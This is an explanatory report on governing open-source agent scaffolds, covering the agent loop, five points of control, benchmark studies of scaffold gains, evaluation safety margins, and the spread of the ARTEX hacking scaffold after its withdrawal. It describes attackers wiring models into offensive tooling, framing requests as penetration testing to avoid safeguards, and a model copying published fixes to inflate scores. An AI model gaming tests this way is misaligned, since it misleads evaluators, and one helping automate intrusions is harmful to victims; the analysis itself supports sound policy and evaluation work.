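# Governing AI capabilities added by open-source agent scaffolds

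## What an agent scaffold is and where rules can reach it

An agent scaffold is software that surrounds an AI model and lets it act. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The scaffold adds a memory, tools such as a web browser or a way to run code, and a loop that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to it. The model and scaffold together make an agent, which works in steps towards a goal.

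Some engineers say "harness" or "wrapper" instead of "scaffold". *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses "harness" for the code that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the tools and memory attached to it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) uses one word for the whole layer, because the two parts do not stay separate once an agent is running. The broad sense is more useful for regulation, since people who publish a scaffold normally publish all of it at once.

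Anyone who can program can write a scaffold around a released model (one that outsiders can use) and publish it online for others to copy. When people outside the model's laboratory publish a scaffold this way, it is called a community scaffold. Most community scaffolds do ordinary work, but they are dual-use, meaning they can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Code that lets a model search files and run commands can help with office work or with breaking into computer networks. Much of the regulation written for advanced AI addresses the companies that train models, but community scaffolds add capability after those companies have finished their work.

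### Models, weights and access

A model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train a model, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through it and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are a set of files, and anyone with those files and adequate computers can run the model for a tiny fraction of that sum.

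The same assessment lists seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models released with weights, data and code and no restrictions. For scaffolds, the most important division is between model providers, which keep the weights on servers they own or rent and sell access, and developers that put the weights online. Providers usually sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Anyone can download these open-weight models and run them without asking.

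After releasing a model, a provider can still monitor use, limit the rate of requests, update safeguards, investigate abuse, revoke accounts or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a developer loses all of these controls over a copy that someone has downloaded. The new holder can remove safety mechanisms and build the model into an agent with tools without the developer knowing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise lists the inability to withdraw access and to monitor use among the distinctive properties of open-weight models.

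The most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. A scaffold author blocked by a provider can therefore switch to an open-weight model and lose, on average, a few months of progress.

### The agent loop, step by step

Gertler and colleagues illustrate the parts of a scaffold with a harmless agent, a research assistant that uses a web browser. Suppose its user wants to know what year a town's bridge opened.

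1. Goal. The user types the question. The scaffold combines it with standing instructions (prefer primary sources, record web addresses, flag conflicting evidence) and a list of available tools: search the web, open a page, extract text from a PDF, write a note.
2. Model call. The scaffold sends all of this to the model as one long text. The model returns a short text in an agreed format, in effect a request to search for the bridge's name. Nothing has yet happened in the outside world.
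3. Tool action. The scaffold checks the request against its permission rules and runs the search. Searching and reading go ahead automatically. Signing in to a site, uploading a file or submitting a form would have to wait for the user's approval.
4. Result. The scaffold adds the search results to the text and saves a list of sources.
5. Repeat. The scaffold calls the model again with the longer text. The next output is a request for a PDF of council records, and the one after that for an old newspaper page. If the records give 1931 and the newspaper 1932, a later output should contain both dates and a warning that they conflict. The loop ends when the output is an answer, or when the run reaches a limit on time or on the number of rounds.

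In this example, the scaffold contains every part that interacts with the outside world and most of the limits on what the program does. Gertler and colleagues separate the sandbox, which determines what the program can technically reach, from the permission rules, which determine what it may do there without asking. Either can fail while the other still works. In a published scaffold, both are code or settings that anyone who downloads it can delete. They can also replace the PDF reader with a program that scans networks for weaknesses. The five steps would stay the same, although a model with working safeguards might refuse some of the requests.

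*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model with weights θ coupled to a scaffold Σ, which comprises prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Retraining changes θ, which is slow and has lasting effects. Rewriting Σ leaves θ unchanged and is typically faster and easier to reverse. Developers of community scaffolds work only on Σ.

### Community scaffolds since 2023

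Community scaffolds first drew wide attention with Auto-GPT, which Toran Bruce Richards uploaded on 30 March 2023 to GitHub, a service where people publish and copy software. Auto-GPT used GPT-4, which OpenAI had released only weeks before. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, describes a second scaffold, BabyAGI, by Yohei Nakajima. Nakajima described himself as primarily an investor and new to GitHub, and was surprised when other developers began running his code. His original version did not carry out the tasks it generated, but other developers soon published versions that did.

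These early agents often failed. Auto-GPT tended to repeat the same subtask endlessly, which could run up a large bill because OpenAI charged for every model call. Kahn nonetheless warned that software able to write and execute code could run cyberattacks or fraud schemes. The investor Nathan Benaich told him that such agents might in future run on free, open models as capable as GPT-4, which they now do.

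OpenClaw, the most prominent recent example, was first published under another name by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger on 24 November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as Signal or Telegram, and works with a model the user chooses, either from a provider or open-weight. By 2 March 2026 the project had 47,700 forks on GitHub, which are copies that others can develop independently. Some Chinese developers had adapted it to the DeepSeek models and to domestic messaging apps. Users also extend OpenClaw with add-ons called skills, which attackers have exploited. *ASTELD* (2026), which includes a case study of OpenClaw, links a large campaign of malicious skills to the project's permissive licence and lack of built-in governance. Apple's App Store reduces that risk through central review, but this makes it less open.

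OpenClaw is one of many open-source agent projects. Boysel's *Agentic AI Momentum Report* (2026) tracked 116 open-source projects for the Linux Foundation, a body that supports open-source software. The 34 projects that supply frameworks and infrastructure together had roughly 226,000 forks. Many forks are unused, so this figure is a better measure of how many copies exist than of how many people are developing them, but the number of copies matters most to anyone hoping to withdraw a scaffold.

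### Why rules for laboratories can miss a scaffold

Rules for laboratories tend to apply during training or during testing before release. Some statutes single out models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. This is a reasonable measure because very large training runs are expensive and few companies can attempt them. But a scaffold needs no training, so changes to the scaffold (Σ in the notation of Ren and colleagues) don't affect the compute measured for the model (θ).

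*Beyond Training* (2026) states, "Compute governance, as currently practised, is a governance of training." Its review of the critics finds broad support for keeping training thresholds as a first screen, but not for relying on them alone. Rules about later changes to a model can also focus too narrowly on training. The European Commission's guidelines include an indicative compute threshold for deciding when someone has substantially modified a model. *Silent Updates* (2026) objects that this threshold applies mainly to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, and does not address many changes made at deployment.

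Tests before release can do better, because evaluators can attach a scaffold to the model they are testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that tries to account for "the tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" that an attacker might use. The reviewers wanted more detail on how the developer accounts for later enhancements. A test of current scaffolds in March cannot include one that a stranger publishes in August. A provider can test the model again after that and tighten its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model can also retest it, but cannot recall the weights.

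How much this matters depends on where an agent's ability comes from. *Beyond Training* attributes it as much to the scaffolding as to the model. Reid and colleagues give the model more weight. They argue that a scaffold is necessary but not sufficient, and that much of the competence of today's agents comes from laboratories training models specifically to plan and use tools. The history fits their view fairly well, since Auto-GPT already had a loop, tools and a memory in 2023 but still got stuck repeating itself. If Reid and colleagues are right, a laboratory's decisions largely determine how much any later scaffold can achieve, and rules for laboratories remain worth having even though they leave a gap.

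### Five points of control

A point of control is a person, company or object through which a rule can affect what someone builds or does. There are five between the writing of a scaffold and any harm it helps cause: the author, the code host, the model provider or the weights, the user, and the target.

Authors decide what to publish, under which licence, and with which permission rules switched on. Some are easy to find. Boysel reports that many leading projects depend on a small number of contributing organisations, so a rule that bound those organisations would cover much of the maintained code. Other authors use a pseudonym or live outside the regulator's country. Authors also lose much of their control over the code once they publish it. The developer of ARTEX, an open hacking scaffold, removed it from GitHub after criminals had used it, but Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex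 tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, reported that forks and archived copies kept it available.

The code host can take down a project or close an account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that doing this for model weights is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but not to motivated people, who can find a copy elsewhere or may already have one. Scaffolds are usually far smaller than model weights, so they are even easier to copy.

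Unlike the author and the host, a model provider has repeated contact with the agent while it works. Every round of the loop requires a model call made through an account, so the provider can look for patterns across calls and cut the agent off partway through a task. With an open-weight model, that contact disappears. Rules can then apply only to the developer's one-time decision to release the weights, and perhaps to the cloud company if the user rents computers to run them.

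The user chooses the goal and is the most natural person to hold legally responsible. Organisations can require staff to get approval before running an agent, and some governments have restricted OpenClaw in state offices. Reid and colleagues observe that private users of such agents approve their own use, so the checks that slow adoption in a company do not apply to them. A rule on use matters for deliberate attackers only if investigators can identify them.

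The last point where rules can apply is the target, the organisation or person whose systems an agent acts on. Multi-factor authentication, regular searches for vulnerabilities, divided networks and offline backups help against an attacker whichever scaffold or model is involved, even when control has failed everywhere else. However, every potential victim has to pay for them, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against AI-related harms in particular.

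### Four questions for earlier cases

Open communities spread dual-use capabilities long before AI agents existed. Useful comparisons include encryption software, hacking tools, 3D-printed guns, home biology, amateur rocketry, drones and image-generating models. In all seven cases, people outside large institutions built or spread the capability, others could copy the designs or methods, and someone tried to set limits, which left a record to examine. Some cases are pure software and others need physical materials such as propellant or living cells, so comparing them can help us judge how much physical requirements matter. The same four questions apply to each case.

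1. What was scarce? Control is easier when a capability depends on something that few people supply. Scaffold code is abundant. Access to a strong model is scarcer, though less so as open-weight models improve.
2. Who could be identified? A rule needs someone to apply to, whether a named author, a company with an office or a customer with an account.
3. How fast did copies spread? The speed that matters is relative to the response. A rule that takes a month to enforce may work on a physical product and fail on a file that people can copy in seconds.
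4. What else did harm require? A design for a gun still needs a printer and ammunition, and a hacking scaffold needs a model and a system with a weakness. Each further requirement is another place where a rule might work.

Comparisons like these can show that a form of control has worked somewhere and what it relied on. They can also show that a proposal relies on a condition scaffolds do not meet, such as a short list of suppliers. They cannot show how likely a control is to work, because the seven cases were hand-picked and the selection favours disputes that became public. A community that quietly talked its members out of publishing something would leave little trace, so the number of failures among the seven should not be read as a failure rate.

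Agents also differ from anything in the older cases. Reid and colleagues compare agents with human organisations and think that familiar practices such as limited permissions and separated duties carry over. They think other practices break down because agents act faster than people can intervene and because one flaw can recur identically in every copy. A scaffold can also become more capable without any change to its code when its user connects a newer model, whereas the file for a printed gun does not improve after it is posted.

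## How much a scaffold adds to a fixed model

Researchers measure what a scaffold adds by running the same model in different scaffolds and comparing its scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking them. The measured differences run from under one percentage point to more than 40. The largest comes from *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, which reports that GPT-4o completed 13.1% of the website errands in the WebArena benchmark in a model-only baseline and 54.6% in the best scaffold. The smallest comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3's score on 642 programming tasks varied by 0.9 points across three scaffolds.

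Much of the disagreement about how much a scaffold adds comes from what it is compared with. Giving tools and a loop to a model that had neither can greatly improve its results, but replacing one competent scaffold with another often changes them little. The second comparison is usually the relevant one for regulation, because anyone can already download a competent scaffold, and a new one adds risk only to the extent that it improves on those.

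### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on one benchmark may be worth more than ten points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match the improvement from a technique applied after training. The calculation has four steps:

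1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance p* of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the technique would reach p*.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ operations solves 40% of a set of tasks alone and 55% with a scaffold. If a model without the scaffold would need 5 × 10²⁴ training operations to solve 55%, the gain from the scaffold is equivalent to using five times as much training compute. A rule covering only models trained with more than 2 × 10²⁴ operations would not cover the first model, even though with the scaffold it performs as well on these tasks as a model the rule does cover.

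Davidson and colleagues estimated gains from published results and ran no new experiments. Often they could give only a minimum. If a small model with a technique beats a larger model without it, the gain is at least the larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost. But these figures include techniques other than scaffolding, such as prompting and further training on selected data. Only one of the survey's three scaffolding entries, an agent called LATS, had enough data to measure. Its gain was more than 10 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with a prompt containing a few worked examples. LATS needed no extra training, but cost about 80 times as much to run.

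The evidence for scaffolds in this unit is one figure for one kind of task. Extra training compute tends to improve a model at many things, so a gain of 10 on short programming problems does not make a model generally equivalent to one ten times larger.

### An early test of elicitation

In 2024 ARC Evals, an evaluation group now called METR, tried to measure how much elicitation could still improve GPT-4's performance. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model that has already been trained. The group assembled 195 moderately easy tasks, including small programming jobs, server repairs, research questions and two beginners' hacking exercises. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and results had levelled off by that point.

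OpenAI's further training made the largest difference. In the same simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of tasks and the June 2023 release on 30%. ARC Evals then gave the scaffold better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at every step. Success rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. It also did not come purely from the scaffold, because ARC Evals had trained the second model on 8,947 human ratings. Two openly published scaffolds, including Auto-GPT, did noticeably worse than ARC Evals' simple one.

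The two tests set different conditions, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the gain of more than 10 for LATS. LATS assumes that an agent can submit several answers and get feedback on each, which the ARC Evals tasks did not allow. Real tasks also differ in how freely they allow retries. A programmer can rerun a test suite many times, but an intruder's failed attempt may alert the target.

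The study supports Reid and colleagues' view that much of an agent's competence comes from the laboratory's training. It is weaker evidence of a ceiling on performance, because ARC Evals could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service, left several obvious techniques untried and expected substantial room for improvement.

### The same model in different scaffolds

The most widely reported comparisons use SWE-bench, which gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source Python project and checks the repair with hidden tests. Its two common subsets are Verified, which has 500 reports that people screened for clarity, and Lite, which has 300. Adding any proper scaffold produced large gains at first. Gertler and colleagues report that GPT-4's score on Lite rose from 2.7% in an early system built around document retrieval to 28.3% in an optimised scaffold called CodeR.

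Guo and colleagues collected SWE-bench Verified scores for reasonably capable scaffolds. GPT-4o solved 23.2% of tasks (116) in SWE-agent and 38.8% (194) in Agentless. Agentless got the better result by leaving the model fewer decisions. Instead of running an open-ended loop, it takes the model through a fixed sequence of finding the fault, repairing it and checking the repair.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% in SWE-agent to 53.6% in PatchPilot. Part of that 20-point difference probably comes from different versions of the model. The lowest-scoring run is labeled 20240620, which suggests the June 2024 version, while the other runs with a version specified in the survey used the October 2024 one. Without the lowest run, the range is 49.0% to 53.6%.

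On SWE-bench with Claude Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines, scored 76.8% (384 tasks), and OpenHands, a full framework with its own browser and file editor, scored 77.6% (388 tasks). The mini-SWE-agent run used extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts. At a medium setting, it scored 74.4%. The runs behind these figures had no common limit on money, time or attempts.

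Scaffolds with similar totals can solve different tasks. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCreate*, compared five open scaffolds, all running GPT-4o, on the 300 Lite tasks. The best scaffold solved 147. Together the five solved 184, but they had only 52 in common. They conclude that every hand-designed scaffold leaves some of the model's ability unused. That is plausible, but the combined figure amounts to five attempts at each task, with no stated budget, and agents often succeed on one run and fail on the next. Running the best scaffold five times would also have raised its total, by an amount the paper does not report. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) supports the narrower point that a scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score.

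*SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most quoted gap, which is sixfold but based on few completed tasks. Of 50 feature requests from the iPhone app of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, Opus 4.5 completed one (2%) in the open scaffold OpenCode and six (12%) in Cursor, a commercial scaffold. The two scaffolds did not have matched compute budgets, and the tests inspected the text of the code changes without running the app. GLM 4.6 completed 8% in OpenCode, more than Opus did, so Opus's low score may reflect a poor match between that model and that scaffold.

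Scores can also change for reasons that have little to do with ability. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent solved 19.3% of tasks when a bare adapter connected its scaffold to the benchmark, and 71.2% with a complete adapter and the same model. With the bare adapter, the agent had submitted most of its repairs in a form that the grading software could not apply. Cheating can raise scores. Dan and colleagues describe a frontier model that copied published fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. A scaffold with open web access can therefore look better just because it lets the model find the answers.

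### Do stronger models make scaffolds unimportant?

Scaffolds arguably matter less as models improve, because laboratories now train models in skills that early scaffolds had to supply. The near tie between 100 lines of code and a full framework is consistent with this.

Four studies from 2026 test a scaffold's effect under better conditions, because each ran the same models and tasks through several scaffolds. One is by Dan and colleagues and another is by Zheng and colleagues. Of the other two, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) used command-line tasks, and *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) used questions that require searching the web and reading files.

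| Study | Tasks and limits | Scaffolds | Model | Gap between best and worst scaffold (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starace | 86 harder GAIA questions, three attempts each | 3 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 (14 if faulty runs count as failures) |
| | | | GPT-5.5 | 6 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 350 fault reports, one hour each | 7 | GLM 5.1 | 10 |
| | | | Qwen 3.6-flash | at least 24 |
| Vats and Golev | 50 command-line tasks, 15 minutes each | 3 | MiniMax M2.5 | 8 |
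| | | | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 2 |
| Dan and colleagues | 642 programming tasks, 50 minutes each | 3 | GLM-5.3 | 0.9 |
| | | | Kimi K3 | 1.7 |
| | | | Inkling | 7.5 |

Zheng and colleagues and Dan and colleagues both found that the weaker model depended more on its scaffold, which favours the argument. Dan and colleagues calculated that the choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least about 96% of the tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could have added very little.

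To test the argument, Starace registered a prediction before collecting data that more capable models would show smaller gaps between scaffolds. On the easier GAIA questions, the prediction held within Anthropic's range: the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku, the weakest model, to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the strongest. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus gained as much as Haiku. These figures exclude runs spoiled by a software fault. The simplest scaffold had a different web tool from the other two and no text editor, so the tools may account for part of the gap. Extended reasoning might also have made up for a weaker scaffold, but Starace switched it off.

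Together, the studies suggest that a scaffold matters most when a task is difficult for the model using it. Opus hardly needed help with the easy questions but needed a lot with the hard ones. Guo and colleagues found the same sensitivity to scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Among 20 models that had run in at least three scaffolds, the median gap between scaffolds was 13.6 points. Scaffolds therefore become unimportant for tasks that a stronger model has nearly mastered, but they may still matter for harder ones. These studies don't establish how much scaffolds affect the newest closed models, because Dan and colleagues reported results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in only one scaffold each.

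Small samples limit these findings. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of three models on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 27 points, but the noise from running each task only once was about 13 points.

### Laboratories' scaffolds and everyone else's

Laboratories have an advantage in building scaffolds because they can train the model and design the scaffold to suit each other. Guo and colleagues collected SWE-bench Verified scores that show a modest lead for proprietary scaffolds. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in a proprietary scaffold, 3.3 points higher than in the best open one, and the lead for Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points.

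On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the order reverses. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 76.4% in Meta-Harness, a scaffold from outside the company. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's Gemini CLI and 80.2% in a scaffold called TongAgents. Every entry had to attempt each task five times within the benchmark's standard time and memory limits. However, the teams chose their own prompts, and a team competing on a leaderboard may tune its scaffold to that benchmark, while a laboratory's product has to serve many kinds of users.

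Even with that allowance, outsiders sometimes get much more from a model than its maker's standard product does. A laboratory that tested only its own scaffold could therefore underestimate what the public can do with the model. But community scaffolds are not always better. AutoGPT trailed a simple design in 2024. Gertler and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on the hard tasks in CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, and report that it solved 6.7% with AutoGPT and 21.5% with a purpose-built scaffold.

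### Ability, cost, skill and scale

A success rate mostly measures what an agent can do with enough time and money. A scaffold can also make the same work cheaper, let less skilled people do it, or let one person do far more of it. These effects often matter more than a few percentage points of success rate.

Cost varies most between scaffolds. In the tests by Vats and Golev, Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of tasks in the Goose scaffold and 50% in OpenCode, but Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many. The scaffolds report tokens slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, running GLM 5.1 on all 350 tasks cost $86 in the cheapest scaffold and $525 in the most expensive, or about $0.39 and $2.18 per solved task.

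Lowering the cost of each attempt can increase an agent's effective ability when someone needs only one success. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of getting into any one of many similar systems, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 40 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. An attacker who can make 40 attempts for what one used to cost is far more dangerous, although the agent's benchmark score would be the same.

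A scaffold can also turn extra spending into better work. Gertler and colleagues describe a comparison in which one model received the same request for a computer game in two scaffolds. A single agent produced a broken game in 20 minutes for $9, while a scaffold with several agents produced a working one in six hours for $200.

Benchmark results are little help in judging how much skill a user needs to get the same performance, because experts set up and run the tests. A published scaffold lowers the skill required, since people who could not have written it can still use it. Writing one is also becoming easier. Hao and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 about 20 example tasks in each of several subject areas and let it rewrite the scaffold of a smaller model, GPT-5 mini. The smaller model then averaged 66% across 13 sets of tasks, compared with 60% with the better human-designed methods. When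 GPT-5 mini did the rewriting itself, the results fell short of human designs in most areas. Someone with access to a strong model can therefore use it to improve a scaffold for a weaker one, including, in principle, an open-weight model that no provider monitors.

### What Anthropic saw among attackers

The benchmarks above mostly involve programming and research. The broadest evidence on deliberate misuse comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's requests to Claude against ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combined the threat the person posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts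 at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

Guru and colleagues found that the usual signs of a dangerous attacker had become less informative. The median account used 16 techniques, which might once have suggested a well-resourced group, but the number of techniques was only weakly related to other indicators of risk. The choice of product did not help either, since 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code. The researchers expect that attackers will come to differ mainly in the scaffolding they build around a model, because it lets them chain the stages of an attack together with little human involvement.

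The main example is a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, whose operators received the maximum score of 100. The campaign used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. Its operators had connected Claude Code to open-source security-testing tools so that the agent could run them itself, examine the results and choose its next step.

This is good evidence that a scaffold made one serious campaign more autonomous, but much weaker evidence of what attackers in general will do. The 832 accounts include only those that Anthropic caught and could describe in enough detail, and all of them used Claude. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. They did not compare similar attackers with and without elaborate scaffolds, so their analysis does not show how much a scaffold raised anyone's chance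 of success. It also does not measure the effect of publishing a scaffold, although criminals' use of the open scaffold ARTEX in 2026 shows that they will use one written by someone else.

### The safety margin for later scaffolds

An evaluator who tests a model before release has to allow for scaffolds that do not exist yet. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers keep a safety buffer by applying protective measures at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. ARC Evals included a similar margin in its example testing protocol to cover improvements that the developer might make before the next test, and those that malicious or reckless outsiders might make, particularly if someone steals the weights.

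In the simplest calculation, if a model becomes dangerous at a score of D on some test, and later scaffolds could add as much as G, the developer should act once the measured score reaches D − G. If D is 50%, the developer would act at 42% using the 8-point improvement that ARC Evals achieved, or at 22% using the 28-point gap that Starace measured for Opus 4.7. The developer of a model that scored 30% would therefore act under the second estimate but not the first.

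Past results do not establish which figure to use, because the gap depends on the model, the task, and the quality of the evaluator's original scaffold. Starace cites earlier work in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. An evaluator who had stopped at 33% would have needed a margin of 29 points just to cover methods that already existed.

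It is also unclear whether a margin should add points to a model's score or multiply it. The rise from 2% to 12% on SWE-Bench Mobile is only ten points, but it is a sixfold increase. A model that scores zero is even harder to judge, because it might need just one more tool to succeed or might be far from succeeding. Using compute-equivalent gain would avoid this problem of scale, but Davidson and colleagues could measure it for only one scaffold, which is too little evidence to set a margin.

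Evaluators can shrink the unknown part by testing more thoroughly. They can try several scaffolds, including the best community ones, allow generous budgets and repeated attempts, and count a task as solvable if any scaffold solves it. In the comparison by Hao and colleagues, that rule would have raised the measured figure from 147 tasks to 184. After such testing, the margin would have to cover only future improvements. But the testing is expensive. Starace's comparison of three scaffolds and five models on 139 questions required 6,255 runs, and tests of dangerous abilities usually involve longer tasks.

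A wide margin restricts some models that would never have become dangerous. How wide it must be depends partly on how long it has to last. A model provider's margin only needs to cover the time until its next test, but the margin for an open-weight model must hold for as long as people find the weights useful.

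## Two open hacking scaffolds, from release to withdrawal

In 2026 attackers used two openly published hacking scaffolds, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, against banks, government bodies and companies in dozens of countries. Their owners withdrew both that autumn. Both were meant for penetration testing, in which an organisation lets someone attack its systems to find the weaknesses. Security agencies call such scaffolds agentic offensive frameworks. Researchers can recognise many running copies of ARTEX from the outside, so there are figures for how far it spread before and after its author withdrew it.

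### ARTEX from release to FBI alert

A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub on 26 July 2026 under an open-source licence, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). The Wall Street Journal has identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese engineer. The same GitHub account already offered ScopeSentry, a program that lists an organisation's internet-facing systems and scans them for weaknesses. ARTEX added agents that could act on the results of such a scan.

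ARTEX is a scaffold that turns a goal written in ordinary language into commands and divides the work among specialised agents, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). It contains no AI model, so the operator supplies one, which can be Claude, GPT or one of several cheaper alternatives, and has little to do after setting the goal. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the attackers' copies that investigators examined. The FBI attributes this to the models' ability, low price and lack of visible safeguards when a request is presented as penetration testing. Greig reports Amazon's finding that groups used ARTEX to steal login keys for AI models, then used the stolen access to search for more keys without paying for a model.

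Criminals were using ARTEX by August, within weeks of its release. The first well-documented victims were South Korean financial institutions, from which attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* describes how the attackers gave themselves away by leaving their working folders, which contained prompts, session histories and ARTEX settings, open to the internet. The folders had been open since mid-August, about seven weeks before the security company CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October. They also showed that the attackers were running Claude Code and Grok alongside ARTEX, so not everything in that campaign was done with ARTEX.

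On 21 September an intruder broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a largely volunteer group that warns organisations about security holes. The company that investigated concluded that the intruder was probably using ARTEX, and had created an account with "artex" in its name. According to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026), DIVD's monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes after the break-in, but no volunteer looked at it until more than seven hours later, in the middle of the night.

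Microsoft connected ARTEX to an attack on the cloud backup service of ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers. It attributed the attack to a group aligned with the Chinese state. The FBI wrote in its original alert that the attack enabled access to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint from six days later, mentions only attempted sign-ins. Attempted sign-ins can fail, so far fewer customers may have lost anything.

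Autumn-27 responded on 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike's report. In a statement quoted in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026), the developer called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent" and denied any connection with the attacks. The developer also said that ARTEX would become closed source and receive no more updates, and the project disappeared from GitHub. Outsiders cannot tell whether the developer deleted it or made it private, because GitHub shows the same "not found" page in both cases.

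The FBI issued its alert on 13 November, five weeks after the withdrawal. It warned that attackers could still get copies, as well as a paid edition called ARTEX PRO.

### What the withdrawal achieved

People had copied ARTEX more than 12,000 times by 8 October, according to a Canadian Centre for Cyber Security figure cited by YAC News. The number of people who copied it may be lower, but Autumn-27 could not recall any of the copies. Someone put an English translation on GitHub the day the original disappeared. By 24 November the translation had more than 6,900 forks and nearly 18,500 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks). The original had collected an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars in its first ten weeks.

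The number of ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which operators run the scaffold, is a better measure of use than forks and stars, which show interest but include many people who never run the project. Many operators leave their consoles visible to the internet, where scanners can find them. The most detailed counts come from Lake's *ARTEX* (2026), written for the internet-scanning company Censys; The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026); and *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) by Shadowserver, a foundation that scans the internet for security threats.

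| Source | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | Early November | Hosts with an exposed ARTEX console | 1,465 |
| The Hacker News | 1 June to 24 November | Internet addresses where a console had appeared | 8,427, of which 7,596 appeared after the withdrawal |
| The Hacker News | Last week of that period | The same | About 4,200 |
| Shadowserver | 23 November | Exposed copies of 15 hacking scaffolds | About 4,200, with ARTEX at around 70% on most days that week |

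All these counts miss consoles behind a firewall, so the true number of installations is higher. They can also count one operator several times, because an operator who moves to a new server gets a new address, and the median console stayed reachable for only eight days. Repeat counting probably explains much of the gap between the weekly figure of about 4,200 for ARTEX and Shadowserver's daily figure, which implies fewer than 3,000. Censys found that about 650 of its 1,465 hosts belonged to two groups of identically configured machines, which leaves roughly 815 distinct installations.

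An ARTEX installation doesn't necessarily belong to an attacker, since researchers and hired testers run it too, and a scan can't determine an operator's intentions. Censys came closest by checking what else was on each machine. It found that 155 of the hosts, about a tenth, also ran at least one other tool often found in attacks. Testers use some of those tools as well, and a careful attacker would keep them on a separate machine, so the share of attackers could be lower or higher than a tenth.

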